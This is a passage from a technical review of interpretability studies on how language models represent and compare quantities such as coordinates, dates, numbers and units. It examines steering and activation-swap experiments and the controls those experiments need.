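where r is the Earth's radius. On the resulting map Chinese and Japanese cities separated, whereas with squared error they had run together. Edits with these probes gave the classifier on DeBERTa-v2 an extra 0.025 in accuracy. For GPT-Neo the total gain was similar, but it came at smaller strengths. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models represent the shape of the Earth as well as the values of the coordinates. That goes rather far, since the two kinds of probe also produce steps of different sizes, and a steeper curve could come from larger steps.

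Even with a better measure of distance, a linear probe for longitude uses a straight direction. Its predicted longitude keeps rising as the push grows, and it gives different values for 200° east and 160° west, which are the same meridian. If the predicted coordinates in the Tokyo experiment move in a straight line from Tokyo (36° north, 140° east) to Buenos Aires (35° south, 58° west), the halfway point is in eastern Kenya. The shorter route crosses the Pacific, where a question about the country has no answer. To represent longitude as a circle, a model needs at least two directions, for instance one for its cosine and one for its sine.

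A model's representation of a city also encodes more than its position. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether one attribute can be changed without affecting the others, using 3,552 cities, each with a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude. The test uses an interchange intervention, which copies the part of the hidden state thought to hold one attribute from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. If that part holds the continent, "Paris is in the continent of" should now continue with "Asia", and "People in Paris speak" should still continue with "French". The final score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. *SAEBench* (2025) applies the same test to sparse autoencoders, tools that split a hidden state into many features of which only a few are active at once. Huang and colleagues warn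 that a perfect score may be impossible, because a model might not store the attributes separately. For example, a city's country determines its continent, and its time zone narrows down its country.

Chen and colleagues' edit has this ambiguity because both of their readouts are countries. If GPT-Neo has only a separate direction for each country, a possibility Gurnee and Tegmark raised, pushing along a latitude probe would change the country without changing the city's represented position. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to ask about something that varies within a country, such as which of two Argentine cities is nearer. Heinzerling and Inui came closer by asking for the latitude itself, but they did not check whether the edited towns had also changed country.

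Modell adds some evidence for regional directions. The method finds the functions of position that a linear probe can predict best, without assuming that they are latitude and longitude. After a rotation to make them easier to interpret, many functions found in Llama 2 7B were large in a single US state and small elsewhere. The same analysis of release dates gave functions that separate the decades. Modell used only the release dates for steering.

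### Dates and directions since 2025

When a model represents a quantity along a straight line, the edit weight α sets both the target value and the strength of the edit. On a curve or a circle, target and strength are separate settings, and recent experiments have mostly varied the target.

Modell's steering experiment fitted a curve φ(z) through the hidden states for release dates z from 1950 to 2020, and added 100·φ(z) to the state at the last token of a title. The test applied this edit to 1,400 songs, films and books, at every layer and for every target year, and recorded the probability of each year as the answer. The likely answers follow the target year, most clearly when the edit is at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work. The effect drops sharply after layer 15 and is gone by layer 20. Except for targets in the 1950s, the model still answered with a year about as often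 as before. The factor of 100 never changes, so the experiment doesn't show how the answer depends on the strength of the edit. By the paper's definitions, φ(z) is the displacement that a date normally causes, so a factor of 1 would be the natural size and 100 looks very large.

Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, steered a different kind of date, the year for which a changing fact should hold. They ran a year such as "2010" through Llama 2, multiplied its activations at one layer by 4, and added them at the same layer to a question about who heads a country's government. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the name of that year's officeholder. For 2010, the 7B model scored 18.4 when the question mentioned no year, 46.2 when it stated the year, and 50.0 with the edit at the best layer. The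 50.0 is somewhat inflated because they chose that layer by comparing scores across layers. Edits after layer 14 did almost nothing in the 7B and 13B models, which roughly agrees with Modell. They kept the factor fixed for each type of edit.

*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) reports weak results from a similar attempt, which amplified features that respond to particular years from 2020 to 2024 by a factor of 5 on nearly every token of the prompt. With only one factor tested, we can't tell whether the amplification was too weak, too strong or in the wrong place. Other recent experiments swap activations between prompts, so they have no steering strength to vary. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) does this with year directions that govern verb tense, and *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language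 Models through Activation Patching* (2026) does it with phrases such as "two hundred miles from". In the second paper, a swap at the end of the number had a strong effect in the earliest layers, but the results are preliminary.

The clearest results across a range of shift strengths come from *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), a study of a model trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan rather than ordinary text. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, the model predicts the next turn. The researchers found that it represents the compass bearing to the destination as an angle in a plane. To find the plane, they sorted hidden states into 16 groups by bearing, averaged each group, and summed the averages twice, once with cosine weights and once with sine weights. The two sums give the two directions needed to represent a circular quantity.

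The edit removes some of the existing bearing and adds a new one. The weight α sets the length of the added vector relative to what remains of the hidden state, so at α = 1 the two are equally long. The table shows the average cosine of the angle between the imposed bearing and the direction the taxi went. A cosine of 1 means the two directions match, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Added bearing, α | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
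|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bearing left in place | 0.701 | 0.904 | 0.905 | 0.843 | 0.505 |
| Old bearing removed | 0.834 | 0.892 | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.512 |

Removing the old bearing helps mainly when the new one is weak. The response barely changes from α = 0.5 to 1, but by α = 2 agreement has fallen to about half. A push twice as long as the rest of the hidden state probably obscures other information the network needs, though Beckmann and colleagues do not test this. The layer also matters. The table comes from layer 15, but they used α = 16 for some illustrations at layer 18. They then varied the angle at α = 1. Over 16 bearings, the taxi's course had a median error of 18.1 degrees, compared with 1.0 for the best route the streets allow.

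A linear probe on the same network predicts the latitude and longitude of intersections with an R² of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained copy. Beckmann and colleagues did not show that the model uses those coordinates to navigate.

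## Deciding which of two quantities is larger

In most of the experiments so far, the model had to write out the quantity that researchers had shifted, such as a birth year or a latitude. A question about which of two people was born first has only two possible answers, however finely the model represents the years. Shifting one person's represented birth year by five years, then ten, then fifteen should change the answer only when that year passes the other person's. Comparison questions therefore test whether later layers use a represented quantity for anything besides writing it out. They also show how a gradual shift affects an answer that can't change gradually.

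### Birth years in yes-or-no questions

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues fitted PLS directions much as Heinzerling and Inui had, but used them on questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They took 5,000 people and places from Wikidata, with their birth years, death years or latitudes, and dropped those whose value Llama 3 8B got wrong when asked directly. With the best of ten wordings, the model correctly compared birth years 75.6 per cent of the time, death years 74.8 per cent and latitudes 56.0 per cent, while guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

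They fitted five PLS components to the hidden states at the last token of each name, and R² was above 0.8 for all three properties. For the edit they left the first name alone and shifted the hidden state at the last token of the second name along the first PLS component, scaled to length one, so α is the distance that the state moves. They scored the result with a measure they call the effect of intervention,

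EI = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f′(xᵢ)],

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to question i without the edit and f′(xᵢ) is its answer with it. The bracket counts 1 if the two answers differ, so EI is the share of answers that changed.

This measure is blunt because it counts changes in either direction. If the edit makes Messi's birth year later, the answer about Cristiano may change from no to yes but should never change from yes to no. An edit that merely confuses the model could change answers both ways and so score higher than one that works properly. Comparison with a random direction helps to address this. The PLS direction changed clearly more answers about birth and death years than the random one did, but for latitude the gap was narrow. El-Shangiti and colleagues suggest that the model was close to guessing on latitude anyway, and its 56 per cent accuracy supports this.

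The edits worked only in roughly the first half of the layers. When the birth-year test was repeated on Mistral 7B, the effect peaked around layer 11 and had disappeared by about layer 16 of 32. In Qwen2.5 7B, it had two peaks, near layers 3 and 12, and stopped abruptly around layer 16 of 28. The Qwen result is weaker evidence, since the model answered at best 58.1 per cent of the comparisons correctly, and four of the ten wordings scored below 10 per cent, presumably because it often didn't reply in the requested form. The cut-off is probably real, though, because Modell saw a similar one for release dates, and Cacioli found that a direction for the size of numbers affected comparisons at layer 5 but hardly at layer 23.

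They conclude that the model first retrieves each person's birth year and then uses the two years to answer. The edits support the claim that the years matter, but don't show how the model compares them. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not explore how the results depend on α, so we can't tell whether the answer flipped when one birth year passed the other.

### How Qwen2.5 brings two numbers together

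Earlier work had traced how GPT-2 picks a later year, but had not shown that the arrangement of its number representations mattered. In September 2026, Hindupur and colleagues traced how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compares plain numbers. Their prompt gives one worked example and then asks for the maximum of two numbers. The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers, so its own mistakes do not confound the results.

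Each test starts from a pair such as 99 and 61 and replaces the larger number with one smaller than both, giving 12 and 61. Without an edit, the model answers the changed prompt with 61. The researchers then copy some part of the activations from the run with 99 into the run with 12. If later layers use that part to determine how large the first number is, the model should treat the first number as the larger one and answer 12. The researchers computed interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on 400 pairs not used to fit the directions.

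The model represents the first number's size along a single direction, u, at that number's last token after layer 13. When hidden states from 2,000 ordered pairs (1,000 random pairs and their reversals) are plotted on two of the main axes of variation, the states for successive numbers form a curve. Distributed alignment search still found a straight direction, u, whose swaps gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.94. The position along u rises roughly with the logarithm of the number. A second search from a different starting point found almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99 between the two. The search used 128 fitting examples because the method overfits easily with fewer. With only 16, it scored 1.000 on those examples and 0.688 on new ones.

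The two numbers still sit at different tokens, and an attention step has to bring them together. Such a step consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which picks out earlier tokens and copies information from them. Head 14 of layer 14 looks back from the second number to the first, whatever the first number's value is, and adds what it finds to the second number's hidden state. The result is approximately

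x = f₁(y₁)·v₁ + f₂(y₂)·v₂,

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are directions, and f₁ and f₂ are functions that rise with the number. Each pair of numbers becomes a point in a plane, with the first number's size measured along v₁ and the second's along v₂.

The head changes the direction of the first number's code as it moves the code, and the sum depends on this change. The directions v₁ and v₂ are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.08, whereas u and v₂ are more closely aligned. If both numbers lay along the same direction with the same spacing, adding them would give the same total for 60 and 10 as for 10 and 60. With separate directions, the sum keeps the two numbers distinct, and a straight line in the plane separates the pairs in which the first is larger from those in which the second is.

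The table gives the IIA for swaps of different parts of the activations, scored on the first digit of the answer. The last two columns give separate results for pairs in which the first number was replaced and pairs in which the second was.

| Part copied | First number replaced | Second number replaced |
|---|---|---|
| u, at the first number, layer 13 | 0.940 | – |
| Whole hidden state at the first number, layer 13 | 0.072 | – |
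| v₁, in the output of head 14 | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| v₂, at the second number, layer 13 | 0.000 | 0.790 |
| v₁ and v₂ as two separate swaps | 0.675 | 0.885 |
| The plane of v₁ and v₂, layer 14 | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| Whole hidden state at the second number, layer 14 | 0.825 | 0.985 |
| One direction after layer 15 | 1.000 | 0.655 |

Intervening on the plane works almost as well as intervening on the whole hidden state of 3,584 entries, which is the best evidence that the model uses the plane to compare the numbers. The claim about head 14 is weaker, because copying the component along v₁ from the head's output changes fewer than half of the answers. Swapping the position along v₁ in the hidden state after the attention step raises the score to 0.710, so other parts of the network probably write the first number along v₁ too.

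In the second row, copying the whole hidden state at the first number moves the position along u exactly as much as copying u alone, yet it flips only 7 per cent of the answers instead of 94. Something else in the copied state must work against the change. Hindupur and colleagues treat the whole-state swap as a reference, not an upper limit, and they note that distributed alignment search can find shortcuts, meaning directions that change the output when edited but play little part in normal processing. This problem doesn't affect the case for v₂, which is the direction in which the hidden states vary most and was not trained on the model's answers. They chose v₂ because a trained direction at that token partly encoded which number was larger, instead of the number itself. The comparison may therefore already have begun by layer 13.

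### From a position in the plane to a decision

A graded version of the edit moved the point around the plane directly. It used nine target values from 15 to 95 for each number, set the two coordinates to their averages for numbers close to the target, and left the rest of the hidden state alone. Each combination of target values was tested on 64 prompts. The outcome measured was the share of answers that named the first number, among those that named either one.

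Lines of equal probability in the plane run roughly parallel to the boundary between "first is larger" and "second is larger", so raising both coordinates together along this boundary leaves the choice about the same. Raising the coordinate along v₁, or lowering the one along v₂, moves the point across the boundary and makes the first number the more likely answer. Equal distances in the plane correspond to unequal differences between numbers. If the spacing were exactly logarithmic, the step from 15 to 25 would be 4.6 times as long as the step from 85 to 95, so a push of fixed size would cross more numbers at the top of the range. Each answer names one number or the other, but the share of answers naming the first number can rise smoothly even if every prompt flips abruptly, as long as different prompts flip at different points.

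The MLP steps of layers 14 and 15 turn the position into a decision. Hindupur and colleagues estimated how much each of the 37,888 neurons in these steps contributed, once for replacements of the first number and once for replacements of the second. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, ranked in the top 20 both times. When the researchers repeated the plane swap but held these twelve neurons at their unedited values, IIA fell significantly.

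Each of the six neurons in layer 14 handles part of the plane of number pairs. Some respond only when the numbers fall in a certain range, and others compare the two numbers within such a range. A neuron in Qwen2.5 can do this because it multiplies two weighted sums of its input, after passing one of them through a function that is close to zero for strongly negative values. Its output is therefore close to zero over part of the plane and bends sharply elsewhere. The neurons in layer 15 combine these local comparisons. Over the whole range of two-digit numbers, their outputs are positive when the second number is larger and negative when it is smaller. They write the result along one direction, where the hidden state takes one of two values.

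Shifting the layer 13 activations along u by degrees changes a continuous quantity, which later layers convert into a yes or a no. The written answer would flip once, as it would in a model that stores only "big" and "small". The two kinds of model can be distinguished only by the activations before the comparator neurons or the probabilities near the flip.

### Why the model answers 3 and not 60

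Swapping the internal representation from the prompt with 60 and 10 into the one with 3 and 10 makes the model answer 3, because the swap changes only which number the model treats as larger. The model still takes the digits of its answer from the prompt, where the first number is 3.

Swapping the whole hidden state at the second number also copies a digit into the answer. In one test, the pair 55 and 70 became 55 and 33, and the copied state came from the last token of 70. The model answered 30. Qwen2.5 reads numbers digit by digit, so the 0 came from the copied state, while the 3 came from the first digit of 33, which the edit did not touch. In another test, where 52 had replaced 89, the model answered 59. These mixed answers explain why the whole-state swap at layer 13 scored 0.980 on the first digit but only 0.115 on the complete number. The plane swap scored 0.948 on the first digit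 and 0.940 on the complete number, because it changed which number the model chose without copying any digits.

A task with three numbers shows more clearly how the model gets from the decision to the position of the largest number. At each number, the model marks along one direction whether that number is the largest so far. For 20, 50 and 30, the marks would be yes, yes and no, and the maximum is the last number marked yes. Hindupur and colleagues suspect that the model uses this order to find the maximum, but they have not confirmed it. They did find a head in layer 20 that attends from the end of the prompt to the largest number. Swaps in the three-number task rarely changed the answer, so they measured how far the swaps shifted the raw scores of the candidate answers. The marks at the second and third numbers both affected these scores.

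### A straight direction inside a curved representation

The states for successive numbers lie on a curve, but the comparison mostly depends on a straight direction through it. The curve is like a spiral staircase, where each step faces a different way and is a little higher than the one before. You can tell which of two people on the staircase is higher up without knowing which way they face. Swapping along u changes only the height, which puts the hidden state off the curve, at a point an ordinary prompt would not reach. The model still wrote a well-formed number, and in 94 per cent of cases it was the predicted one.

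Wurgaft and colleagues found the opposite on other tasks, where straight-line edits left the curve and produced unnatural outputs. Some of those tasks involve cycles, and no single direction can put all the values of a cycle in order, just as none can represent longitude. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to the comparison task and to quantities that fit on a number line. The title of their study is a reply to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which found that a model does use the curvature when it tracks how many characters a line of text contains.

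A successful swap does not always show which part of a curved representation the model uses. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) examines four ordered quantities, including the size of numbers, in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. Clean curves appeared only where the model could work out the quantity from the token itself, and swapping the subspaces containing the representations confirmed that they carried information relevant to the task. But swapping a whole subspace also swaps every straight direction inside it. To find out whether the curve matters, researchers also have to swap a direction on its own and compare the results, as Hindupur and colleagues did.

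### Numbers with units

When quantities have units, the larger number can belong to the smaller quantity. For example, 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested versions of Qwen3 with 4 to 14 billion parameters and of Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion on lengths and weights. They measured how close each comparison was with a margin,

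M = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the units in a common base unit, and the logarithms are to base 10. The first quantity is larger when M is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute +1.96 and the units −2, so M is −0.04 and the second quantity is slightly larger.

All the models compared quantities well when M was far from zero, but were much less accurate when M was near zero. To find out what drove the choices, the researchers fitted regressions that predict how strongly Qwen3-4B prefers one quantity over the other, measured by the difference in the log-probabilities of the two answers. The table shows R² for metric lengths on held-out comparisons.

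| Information given to the regression | All comparisons | M between −0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| M alone | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Size of the number difference and of the unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

In close comparisons, the model's preference depends on which number and which unit is larger, but hardly at all on how much larger it is. Sasaki and colleagues interpret this as the model weighing two rules of thumb against each other instead of converting exactly to a shared unit. They may well be right, but some of the gain could have another cause. For 1.21 m and 1.20 m, M is only 0.004, so a regression on M treats them as almost tied. A good model should still strongly prefer 1.21 m, and the sign of the number difference predicts that preference. If the test set includes many pairs with the same unit, they would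 raise the figure in the last row even if the model used no faulty rule of thumb.

The causal test used distributed alignment search to find one subspace for the number difference and another for the unit difference. Each difference was then copied from a different source prompt. For example, if the base prompt compares 110 cm with 1.2 m, the number difference might come from a comparison of 900 mm with 3 mm (+2.48) and the unit difference from a comparison of 7 cm with 4 m (−2). The sum is +0.48, so the model should now choose 110 cm. These swaps gave the predicted answer in 88 to 96 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent by chance, when made at the last token of the second unit between layers 8 and 20 of Qwen3-4B. Subspaces fitted to the two quantities after conversion to a common scale did worse at every layer reported.

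These swaps are good evidence that the model represents the number difference and the unit difference separately. They are weaker evidence about whether it uses rules of thumb, because the predicted answer depends on the sum of the two differences, M, which is the exact rule. A model that added the differences precisely would pass the same test. The subspaces are also very large, with 512 dimensions each. Together they cover two fifths of Qwen3-4B's 2,560-dimensional hidden state, whereas u in Qwen2.5 is a single direction. Smaller subspaces, down to 256 dimensions in total, gave the same ranking of hypotheses. Sasaki and colleagues swapped whole differences rather than shifting them by degrees.

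A version of Qwen3-4B that reasons in writing before it answers often converts the units. For example, to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it first converted 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm. The comparison then depends on many generated tokens, which makes it much harder to choose a single token and layer to edit.

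## A magnitude direction in Llama 3 and Mistral, and the controls it needs

Qwen2.5 spaces numbers unevenly along its magnitude direction, with large numbers closer together than small ones. Psychologists have studied this kind of spacing in people since the nineteenth century. Cacioli applied their methods to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then pushed the models' hidden states along a fitted magnitude direction. Cacioli registered the hypotheses and criteria for success before collecting any data, and reported the failures as fully as the successes. The intervention is small and its first version failed, so it is a good case for working out which controls such an experiment needs.

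### Weber's law and logarithmic spacing

Suppose you can just tell a weight of 100 grams from one of 110. Weber's law predicts that at 1,000 grams you would need a difference of about 100 grams, because the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the quantity:

ΔS/S = k.

The constant k, here 0.1, is the Weber fraction. A logarithmic internal scale would produce this law because equal ratios take up equal distances on it, so 10 and 12 are as far apart as 100 and 120. If a system can distinguish two values only when they are at least a fixed distance apart on this scale, their ratio must also be at least a fixed size.

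Weber's law concerns values that are close together. *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up of GPT-5.5's Implicit Reading of Visual Encoding* (2026) contrasts it with Stevens's power law, which says that estimates over the whole range are proportional to the quantity raised to a power β. The scale is linear at β = 1 and becomes logarithmic as β approaches 0.

A language model might acquire a logarithmic scale because small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. The appendix to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* gives a short derivation. Let φ(n) be the position of the number n on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(n) its frequency. Where the scale is steep, neighbouring numbers lie far apart and are easy to distinguish. Training that rewards telling common numbers apart should therefore make

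∫ p(n) · log φ′(n) dn

as large as possible while the total length of the scale, ∫ φ′(n) dn, stays at 1. The solution is φ′(n) ∝ p(n), which gives each number room in proportion to its frequency. If p(n) is proportional to 1/n, then φ(n) is proportional to log n.

Cacioli counted six million occurrences of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in a public collection of web pages, and found that frequency falls as n to the power −0.77 instead of −1. Cacioli considers this close enough. But with this exponent, the formula above gives φ ∝ n^0.23, which makes the step from 100 to 1,000 nearly three times as long as the step from 1 to 10. The exponent Cacioli fitted to the models is about 0.01, which makes the two steps almost equal, as they would be on a logarithmic scale. The models therefore seem to compress large numbers more than the formula predicts. Cacioli also stresses that this evidence is correlational,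 since nobody retrained a model on text with different number frequencies.

### The spacing of the hidden states

To measure the spacing, Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences such as "The number 70 is a quantity", averaged the hidden states for each number, and measured the distance between every pair of averages. Cacioli then compared how well three formulas predicted these distances, one using the difference between the numbers, one the difference between their logarithms, and one the difference between the numbers raised to a power. Cacioli repeated the procedure with durations from a second to a year and physical distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

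Logarithmic spacing fitted better than linear spacing for both models and all three kinds of quantity, in each of the 16 later layers that the registered test covered. For numbers in Llama's best layers, logarithmic spacing explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variance in the distances, and linear spacing explained 14 to 32 per cent. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better than linear spacing in all 14 layers tested in Qwen2.5 7B, which was added later. For durations, a power law fitted better than logarithmic spacing in 9 of Llama's 16 layers.

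Cacioli acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressive functions. The distances are also measured across all 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state, so they are affected by any bends in the curve on which the numbers lie. Logarithmic distances therefore don't establish that the numbers are spaced logarithmically along a single straight direction.

A month later, *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) used the same data to measure how much the hidden state for one number varies across the five sentences. The variation shrank as numbers grew, whereas in people and animals the noise in an internal magnitude grows in proportion to the magnitude. Along the main magnitude axis in Llama 3 8B Instruct, it fell roughly as n to the power −0.19, so the variation at 1,000 was about a quarter of that at 1. Numbers that are more common in text varied more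 (ρ ≈ 0.84), perhaps because they appear in more kinds of sentence. Five sentences give only a rough estimate for any one number, but the trend had the same sign at all 48 combinations of model and layer. If it holds, a push of fixed length takes a large number much further outside its normal range than a small one.

The models sometimes compared quantities poorly even when their hidden states spaced them clearly. Cacioli asked the models which of two expressions was larger, for example "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2 per cent when the larger quantity was 5 per cent bigger to 89.2 per cent when it was three times as big. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio. Both models performed at chance on durations and distances, although their hidden states were spaced just as logarithmically.

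Those last prompts mixed units, such as "1 year" and "200 days". Hidden states were less alike for equal quantities in different units than for different quantities in the same unit, so the models may have no single direction for duration that works across units. This would fit Sasaki and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-4B encodes numbers and units separately. Cacioli had registered a single-unit fallback test for this case but did not run it, so the models might still compare durations well when all are in seconds.

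### The registered test and the rerun

For the intervention, Cacioli fitted a ridge probe to predict the logarithm of a number from its hidden state and used the probe's weights as the magnitude direction. The registered test used 200 prompts that compare numbers written in digits. At four doses, Cacioli compared the change in the answer's probability with the changes caused by shifts along ten random directions.

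Llama scored 51.5 per cent and Mistral 43.0, both below the pass mark of 75. Cacioli attributes this to a ceiling, because the models already answered 97.6 and 99.4 per cent of these prompts correctly. A ceiling can hide much of an edit's effect. An edit that raises a probability from 0.786 to 0.814 raises the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by about 0.175. The same increase in log-odds raises a probability of 0.976 by only 0.004, and one of 0.994 by 0.001. Recording log-odds instead of probabilities would have avoided much of the problem.

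The ceiling is a less convincing explanation for Mistral's result. Elsewhere in the study, Cacioli reports that Mistral scored 50.0 per cent on comparisons between numbers in digits, because its choice depended on the position of the options. The two figures can't both describe the same task. If the 50.0 per cent is right, the test failed in Mistral because its answers didn't depend on the numbers, not because of a ceiling.

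Cacioli then ran an exploratory version with the harder "three dozen" prompts, with these results:

| | Llama 3, layer 5 | Llama 3, layer 23 | Mistral, layer 13 | Mistral, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an edit | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| Mean size of the change in probability | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Ratio to the random directions | 4.07 | 1.22 | 2.85 | 2.29 |
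| Response as the dose rises | steady fall | flat | steady fall | flat |

At layer 5 of Llama, shifting the representation along the magnitude direction moved the answer four times as far as shifting it along a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing is clearest, the magnitude direction had almost no effect. Cacioli concludes that the model does not use its most orderly representation of magnitude to compare magnitudes.

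For layer 23, the table gives a shift of 0.001, but the discussion gives 0.011, against 0.009 for random directions. The printed ratio of 1.22 doesn't settle which is right, because 0.0011 and 0.0009 have the same ratio as 0.011 and 0.009, and 0.0011 rounds to the table's 0.001. Either both numbers in the discussion are missing a zero or the table has one wrong digit. The shift at layer 23 was a twenty-fifth of the shift at layer 5 if the table is right, and two fifths if the discussion is. The magnitude direction barely beat the random ones in either case, but "almost nothing" is a fair description only if the table is right.

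The layer 5 result is also modest. The 0.028 is an average of absolute changes, which counts movements both up and down, although Cacioli says that the sign was correct. The table gives only a label for each response curve, so it supports a monotonic response but doesn't show whether equal doses produced equal steps. There were only ten random directions, so even if the fitted direction beats them all, that rank alone could arise by chance one time in eleven.

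### A probe that fits everything

The direction is the weakest part of the experiment. The probe has a weight for each of the 4,096 entries of a hidden state, plus a constant, but only 26 numbers to fit. The exact solutions therefore have at least 4,071 free dimensions, and the probe would fit just as perfectly if the numbers were in random order. Cacioli reports an R² of 1.0 at every layer and accepts that the fit could not help choose a layer. Ridge regression returns a single answer, close to the exact solution with the smallest weights, only because its penalty favors small weights.

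Cacioli checked the direction with principal component analysis, requiring positions along the largest component to correlate above 0.80 with the logarithm of the number. This check gives good evidence that an axis ordered by size exists, but it doesn't measure the angle between that axis and the probe's direction, so the probe's direction could still lie largely off that axis. In Emneby and colleagues' birth-year experiment, pushing along the direction that best fitted the training data moved the answers no closer to their targets. Cacioli could have avoided the problem by pushing along the principal component itself, or along the difference between the average states for large and small numbers.

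Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*, recovered numbers from language model embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95, although the principal components explained less than 40 per cent of the embeddings' variance.

The direction is uncertain enough that the probe may have picked a poor one at layer 23, which would explain the flat response there. Cacioli suggests two other explanations, that the later layers read magnitude nonlinearly or that they read it from several subspaces at once. The information may also have already moved from the edited token to another, since in Qwen2.5 an attention head has copied the first number's size to the second number by layer 14. In describing the method, Cacioli does not say which token was edited. If it was a number's token, an edit at layer 23 would do little even if the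 model's answer depended entirely on that number's size.

### Zhu and colleagues on late layers

Cacioli cites earlier work on addition in support of the late-layer result. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained ridge probes on problems such as "What is the sum of 2936 and 3519?" and steered Mistral 7B. Their probe predicted the model's own answer from the last token of the question. They scaled the probe's direction to length 2 and added it at six neighbouring layers while the model wrote each new token. They counted an edit as successful if the model wrote a larger number than before.

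Edits at layers 14 to 19 had the best success rate, 0.73, and in one example changed the answer from 6455 to 12515. Edits at layers 0 to 5 produced gibberish, and edits at layers 25 to 30 left the answer at 6455. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the number in late layers is "simply remembered but not used", and that the model decodes its answer from some other subspace.

These words come from an appendix and explain the result of an intervention, but Cacioli quotes them as if they came from the main text and describes the observation as correlational. The section that Cacioli cites contains a different claim, about tokens. There Zhu and colleagues copied whole hidden states from a run in which the first number was 9999. Copying them at tokens that were not part of a number changed almost nothing, so Zhu and colleagues concluded that the model only memorises the values stored at those tokens.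 Copying at the number tokens had the most effect before layer 14, and copying at the last token had the most effect after layer 20. Late layers therefore hold information that determines the answer, but the probe's direction doesn't control it.

In both studies, a push along one ridge-probe direction does little in late layers. Cacioli treats this as independent confirmation, but the methods are similar enough that both could miss the same effect. The edits also target different things, since Zhu and colleagues pushed the sum while Cacioli pushed along a direction for the numbers being compared.

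Zhu and colleagues' linear probes recover the base-2 logarithm of each number, so the linear encoding they reported conflicts little with logarithmic spacing. Cacioli, however, also credits the geometry results with settling a dispute between the two.

They also tried to raise the probe's reading by an exact amount o′, with the edit

d = o′ · W/|W|²,

where W holds the probe's weights. By construction this adds o′ to the reading, yet the model kept giving its original answer. They suspect that a straight push takes the hidden state out of the region where the model can interpret it. The edit may also have been too short, because its length is o′/|W|, which shrinks as the weights grow. The probe had about 7,200 training examples and almost no penalty, a setting in which unimportant axes can receive large weights. Comparing the length of this edit with the 2.0 that worked would show which explanation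 is more likely. Until someone does, the study supports steering a sum upwards or downwards, but not by a chosen amount.

### What each control catches

The protocol in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* has four controls. The paper's experiments steered concepts such as Paris, but the same errors can occur when steering quantities.

Researchers should choose the layer, strength and direction on one set of examples and score the edit on another. This catches effects that come from picking the best of many noisy results. In one model in the audit, single neurons' selectivity for a concept fell from about 6 standard deviations on the examples used to choose them to about 2 on new ones. Cacioli tested several layers in the exploratory rerun and highlighted one early and one late layer for each model. Choosing the layers on 100 prompts and testing them on the other 100 would show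 how much of the 0.028 remains.

The push should also be a stated share of the hidden state's length, so that the edit is

h + c·‖h‖·d̂,

where d̂ has length one and c is the share. This catches comparisons between doses that only look equal. Without this scaling, the direction's length varied from 12 to 27 per cent of the hidden state's length across five sizes of Qwen3. The same concern applies across layers, because hidden states usually grow longer with depth. Cacioli gives doses from 0.25 to 1.00 without expressing them as a share of the hidden state, so the same dose may have been a weaker push at layer 23 than at layer 5. A ratio to random directions doesn't fix this, since a push that is too weak has little effect in any direction.

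Even with comparable units, testing a direction at a single strength is not enough. In the audit, the effect rose with strength, peaked and then fell as the model's output broke down. For example, a Paris direction at c = 0.2 moved the setting of a short story by Llama 3.1 8B to a Parisian street, but at c = 0.35 the model mostly repeated "Parisian".

Testing different directions shows when an edit merely disturbs the model. The audit required the chosen direction to favour the target, a control concept's direction to reverse the effect, and random directions to do neither. For a quantity, a negative shift should lower the answer, and another quantity's direction should have less effect. Random directions can't replace testing the other quantity's direction, because they would not have revealed the off-target effects in Llama 2.

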